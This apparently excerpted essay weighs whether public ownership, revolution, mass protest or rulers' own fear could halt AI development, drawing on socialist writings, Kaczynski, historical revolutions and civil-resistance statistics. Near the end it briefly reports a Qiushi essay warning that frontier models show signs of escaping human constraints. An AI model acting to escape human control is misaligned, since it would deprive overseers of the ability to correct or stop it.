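On 1 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American public own half of the largest AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he takes it as certain that AI will change the world and asks who will own and control that future. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication that opposes the plan, the companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, and the government would get votes and board seats to block harmful decisions.

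Other socialists disagree about how much ownership would help. Dustin Guastella supports public ownership in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that AI companies built their models from everyone's work. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) replies that state ownership guarantees nothing, since Donald Trump also wants a government stake. It argues that the people AI affects should decide how companies develop it. Kampf-Lassin (2026), in *It's Time to Topple the AI Oligarchy*, presents even the fight against data centres as part of an effort to make AI work for the public.

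Revolutionary groups want to replace the state, but most would keep AI. The World Socialist Web Site calls for workers to expropriate the technology companies, run them as public utilities and use the gains to shorten the working week. The movement behind it launched a chatbot, Socialism AI, in December 2025. The site's *Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (2026) gives the chatbot's position as "not yes or no to AI, but who controls it". The International Communist League, a rival Trotskyist group, agrees that "which class rules" is what matters. In *The dual nature of AI*, the Communist Party USA expects AI to "uplift humanity" under socialism.

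Public ownership could even make AI harder to stop. The World Socialist Web Site warns that a state holding half the shares would have an "overriding fiscal interest" in keeping their price up. Half of OpenAI would be worth $425 billion at the company's $850 billion valuation, and a government that stopped its research would destroy much of that investment. Norway, whose oil fund Sanders cites as a model, still produces oil. A workers' government that relied on AI to shorten the working week would also be tempted not to stop it.

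### Socialists who want AI ended

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* comes closer to the full argument. It describes AI as a weapon in a class war and says investors fund it because it makes workers' knowledge cheaper and so weakens their bargaining power. It argues that a new owner would not change the technology's purpose, and therefore calls for "a socialist movement against AI". Someone could accept all of this and still seek a ban from an existing government.

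The call for revolution is clearer in *Inhuman Power*, a 2019 book by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. According to the summary by its publisher, Pluto Press, AI could make humanity obsolete, a fate "only avoidable by communist revolution". In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie, Dyer-Witheford says he expects capital to become gradually independent of human workers, leaving them as "a labor force without force". He proposes "refusal", which includes strikes, protests by technology workers and the break-up of the AI industry.

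But Dyer-Witheford wants refusal to make room for "real collective governance and direction of AI" rather than to end AI permanently. According to Mario Khreiche's *Book review*, the book's last chapter, "Communist AI", discusses whether revolutionaries could adapt capitalist machinery to their own purposes, and describes the task as both difficult and necessary. It is difficult because the pursuit of profit can shape "the very design of technology", according to a passage that Minotakis and Faras quote in *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*.

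*Inhuman Power* faces the same timing problem as a strike against AI, because workers would have to carry out the revolution before AI took away their power.

Another Marxist argument implies that AI investment might stop without a revolution. *Nationalization* (Case, 2026) starts from Marx's theory that only human labour creates value. On this theory, companies that replace workers with machines shrink the source of their own profits, and investors eventually stop investing. Most economists reject the theory, though AI spending could slump for other reasons. A slump would leave existing chips and models in place, and research could resume when investors regained confidence.

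### Kaczynski's argument against reform

Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) recounts that he then threatened to kill more people unless newspapers printed his manifesto. Relatives recognised his writing style and contacted the police. He died in prison in 2023.

He despised the left, and thought that governments of every kind obey technical necessity, so changing who owns the technology would achieve nothing. In his view, reform fails because each new technology looks useful by itself, and people then come to depend on it. Cars, for example, were optional at first, but cities spread out around them until many people needed one. He also argued that groups that limit their technology lose to groups that don't, and that a law against a technology fails for good if researchers get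 past it even once. He concluded that revolutionaries would have to destroy industrial society as a whole.

The point about laws is partly right. If a ban has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has about an even chance of lasting 35 years and only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. But campaigners who want only a delay would welcome 35 years. Kaczynski's own solution has the same weakness, because people could rebuild industry. Moen points out that preventing this would require the revolutionaries to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education.

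Gene editing is a good test of Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove one technology and keep the rest. He predicted that few people would resist a genetic technique that prevented hereditary disease, and that one improvement would lead to another until humans were manufactured products. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. China sentenced him to three years in prison, and by 2020 about 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Those countries kept the rest of modern medicine, and none needed a revolution to pass the prohibition. But the prohibitions are still recent, and editing embryos offers no military advantage.

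Moen objects mainly to Kaczynski's value judgments, which count the harms that technology causes but hardly any of those it prevents. Kaczynski thought people without modern medicine could accept disease "stoically", but he never considered whether people in industrial societies could accept bureaucracy or office work the same way. Global life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, which matters a great deal to anyone without this double standard. Moen also notes that Kaczynski denied that anyone could predict a society's development, yet predicted that ours must end in either extinction or a comfortable captivity.

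There is no sign that his bombs stopped any line of research. An essay republished by Bunk calls some of his criticisms of technology incisive but concludes that his methods "had no chance of solving those problems".

### What revolutionary governments did with technology

The two largest communist revolutions produced governments that pursued advanced technology as hard as they could. Lenin defined communism in 1920 as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. He also wanted Soviet factories to study Frederick Taylor's time-and-motion methods, which American unions hated. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that their country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

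Mao Zedong publicly dismissed the atomic bomb as a "paper tiger", but approved a Chinese programme in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first crisis over Taiwan. China tested its first bomb in 1964. By then it had no large private owners who could have demanded the weapon. Step 2 of the argument gives two motives for building AI, profit and military power, and a revolution against capital would remove only the profit motive.

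Revolutionary governments have sometimes suppressed a science. In 1948 the Soviet authorities outlawed genetics because Stalin favoured Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes existed, and geneticists could not work freely again until the mid-1960s. Soviet newspapers also attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudo-science, but Soviet engineers were building computers at the same time, partly for the nuclear and missile programmes. Ideology stopped genetics, which the generals did not think they needed, but it did not stop computing.

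Iran's revolutionaries stopped a strategic technology for a while. After taking power in 1979, they dropped most of the shah's plans for nuclear power stations, which many of them regarded as a wasteful Western scheme. They revived the programme in the 1980s, during the war with Iraq.

The Khmer Rouge, who seized power in Cambodia in 1975, came closer to rejecting modern life altogether. They emptied the cities and abolished money, and between 1.5 and 2 million people died under their rule. But they still planned to export rice to pay for industry, and they imported weapons from China. They had ruled for less than four years when the Vietnamese army overthrew them.

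A movement formed specifically to stop AI might behave differently, because if it feared extinction it would have a strong reason to keep its promise. Lenin had no such fear of electricity. But a revolution needs many allies, and most of today's revolutionary socialists want to use AI. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticises socialists for treating technology as "a neutral kit" that will serve good ends once better institutions exist. A government that held that view and had an armed rival would probably build AI.

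### Revolution in one country

A revolution in the United States would leave China's AI companies running. Case makes a similar argument against nationalisation. He says that AI research is expanding in every country and that one state cannot contain its effects. He wants international control of AI and "a new government" in Washington, but that government would still have to get other governments to agree to international control. Kaczynski accepted that his revolution had to be worldwide. He hoped the collapse of the American economy would cause a crisis everywhere that revolutionaries in other countries could use.

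Revolutions sometimes spread. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe within a few months in 1989, but most of them had depended on Soviet troops, and Mikhail Gorbachev had decided not to use them to save those governments. Neither the American nor the Chinese government depends on another country to stay in power. The Bolsheviks expected a revolution in Germany to rescue theirs, but the German revolution failed.

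A revolution could also halt AI by accident. By 1921, after revolution and civil war, Russia's large-scale industry was producing only about a fifth as much as before the First World War, and it did not recover until the later 1920s. A similar collapse in America would stop investment in new models for years, whatever the new government wanted. But it would also scatter the people who know how to build them. Igor Sikorsky, who had designed bombers for the tsar, left Russia in 1918 and later developed helicopters in the United States. An AI researcher could likewise leave with a copy of a model and continue the work abroad, and fighting around the labs would make models easier to steal.

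### How often movements overthrow governments

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Among mainly non-violent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mostly to the number of people taking part. More people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and soldiers are more likely to disobey orders when the crowd may include their relatives.

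Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. This became known as the 3.5% rule, and climate campaigners adopted it as a target. That share is about 12 million people in the United States or 2.4 million in Britain, where the largest AI march so far drew about 1,000.

In 2020 Chenoweth identified two exceptions to the rule, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, and warned against treating a pattern in past campaigns as a law. Few campaigns have been that large, so the pattern rests on a small number of cases. The researcher Kyle Matthews criticised the climate group Extinction Rebellion for relying on the rule, because most of the evidence comes from attempts to remove undemocratic governments and may not apply to changing policy in a democracy.

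Hong Kong shows how the two aims differ. On 16 June 2019, protesters marched against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. The police counted 338,000 people at the peak, about 4.5 percent of the population, while the organisers claimed 2 million. The government withdrew the bill that autumn. Protesters who also wanted free elections did not get them, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law and used it to jail many of the movement's leaders.

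Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that since 2010 fewer than 34 percent of non-violent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth suspects that movements now rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, while governments have learned how to divide them. If campaigns in the United States and China each had an independent 34 percent chance of success, the chance of both succeeding would be about 12 percent. This estimate is too high because neither country has such a campaign.

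### Why a threat may be enough

A movement strong enough to overthrow a government might be able to stop AI without doing so. Suppose a ruler values staying in office at 100 and AI adds *b* to that. If the ruler continues with AI and the chance of being overthrown is *p*, the expected value is (1 − *p*)(100 + *b*). If the ruler halts AI and the protesters go home, the value is 100. The ruler should give in when *p* is greater than *b*/(100 + *b*).

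| What AI adds to the value of office (*b*) | Risk of overthrow at which the ruler should give in |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 75% |

A movement with a 34 percent chance of success could win a halt from any ruler who thought AI raised the value of holding office by no more than about half. A revolution would be necessary only if the ruler valued AI more than that, underestimated the movement or expected the protests to continue after a halt. Robert Ovetz comes close to this view in Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work* (2023). He wants capitalism abolished, but he thinks workers are most likely to force a decision on whether to ban AI by threatening to disrupt the economy.

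Supporters of revolution can reasonably reply that a ruler who halts AI under threat can restart it once the crowds have gone home, and that it may be hard to bring them out again. But the government could make a halt credible by destroying chips or admitting foreign inspectors. A revolutionary government would have to do the same, since its successors could also restart AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a more drastic halt than most revolutionaries do, but he wants states to impose it by law. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for a worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Critics accused him of encouraging violence. He has rejected attacks by individuals, partly because they would not work. If every developer has to stop, killing a researcher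 or burning down one lab leaves the others running, and it makes governments less willing to listen to people who want a ban.

Yudkowsky's plan still depends on force, as every law does. But a company could avoid that force by obeying a rule it knew in advance, whereas Kaczynski's victims had no warning and no rule they could have obeyed. The more serious difficulty is that states would have to agree to the rule, and strong ones would have to accept it themselves, which requires rulers who want AI stopped.

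### When rulers fear the technology themselves

Step 3 assumes that rulers will always want AI and leaves out the possibility that they will come to fear it, as Ronald Reagan came to fear nuclear war. Rulers who feared AI could act against it without a revolution or a mass movement.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and ordered the destruction of its stocks. His advisers thought the country hardly needed germ weapons because it had nuclear ones, and that perfecting them might give poorer enemies a cheap way to kill on the same scale. Public pressure contributed, especially after nerve gas from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, but nobody could have forced Nixon to go so far. The decision is only a partial precedent for AI, because the United States has no substitute for AI as it had for germ weapons,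 and because the Soviet Union secretly kept expanding its own germ weapons programme.

China's government has acted against profitable technology companies when it felt they threatened its control. In November 2020 it stopped Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of specialised computers. China had about three-quarters of the world's mining in 2019. After the ban, much of it moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, but by early 2022 secret miners had brought China's share back to about a fifth.

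These cases are evidence against step 1 in China, where the ruling party can impose heavy losses on investors. The Bitcoin ban also shows that an existing government can shut down a large computing industry within months, though not completely and not abroad. However, AI offers the state a military advantage that Bitcoin did not.

A ruler who fears that nobody will be able to control AI has a reason to stop it, but one who fears that a company or a foreign rival will control it has a reason to seize it or build it faster. Most of the American evidence from 2026 fits the second fear. In June, according to the World Socialist Web Site, Trump signed an order that gives the government early access to the most powerful models so that it can check them for security risks. In the same order, the government promises to work closely with industry to deploy the technology rapidly. Trump also confirmed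 that his administration had spent more than a year negotiating for a stake in OpenAI.

Official Chinese warnings have come closer to the second kind. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (rapid self-improvement by AI) could threaten human survival. The party controls the journal, so party leaders were at least willing to let officials read this. The essay is weaker evidence of what they will do, because a government that is behind in a race can warn sincerely about the danger and still try to catch up.

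*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives also urged the United Nations to act on AI in September, just as Sanders unveiled his bill. This counts against the view that owners of capital will always defend AI. But the executives risked little, because the United States and China can each veto any binding resolution of the UN Security Council. If a leading lab stopped a major training run before a law required it, that would be much stronger evidence.

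Some writers outside the socialist tradition have tried to describe a ban that elites might accept out of fear or disgust. In *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that warnings about extinction persuade too few people, because anyone can answer an imagined catastrophe with an imagined utopia. He wants human-like AI to become a moral taboo, as human-animal hybrids are. A taboo can bind officials and scientists as well as the public, but it usually takes a long time to form, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots.

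A 2023 essay in Compact, an American political magazine, proposes an indefinite ban on most advanced AI through "a peaceful, pre-emptive reformation". It predicts that Washington and Beijing will share an interest in keeping military AI narrow, because a rogue system could endanger both governments. But the proposed ban would let each of them keep developing AI for defence, to stay level with rivals. That exemption covers the projects that rulers would be most reluctant to give up. By December 2026, neither government had publicly abandoned such a project for fear of losing control of it.
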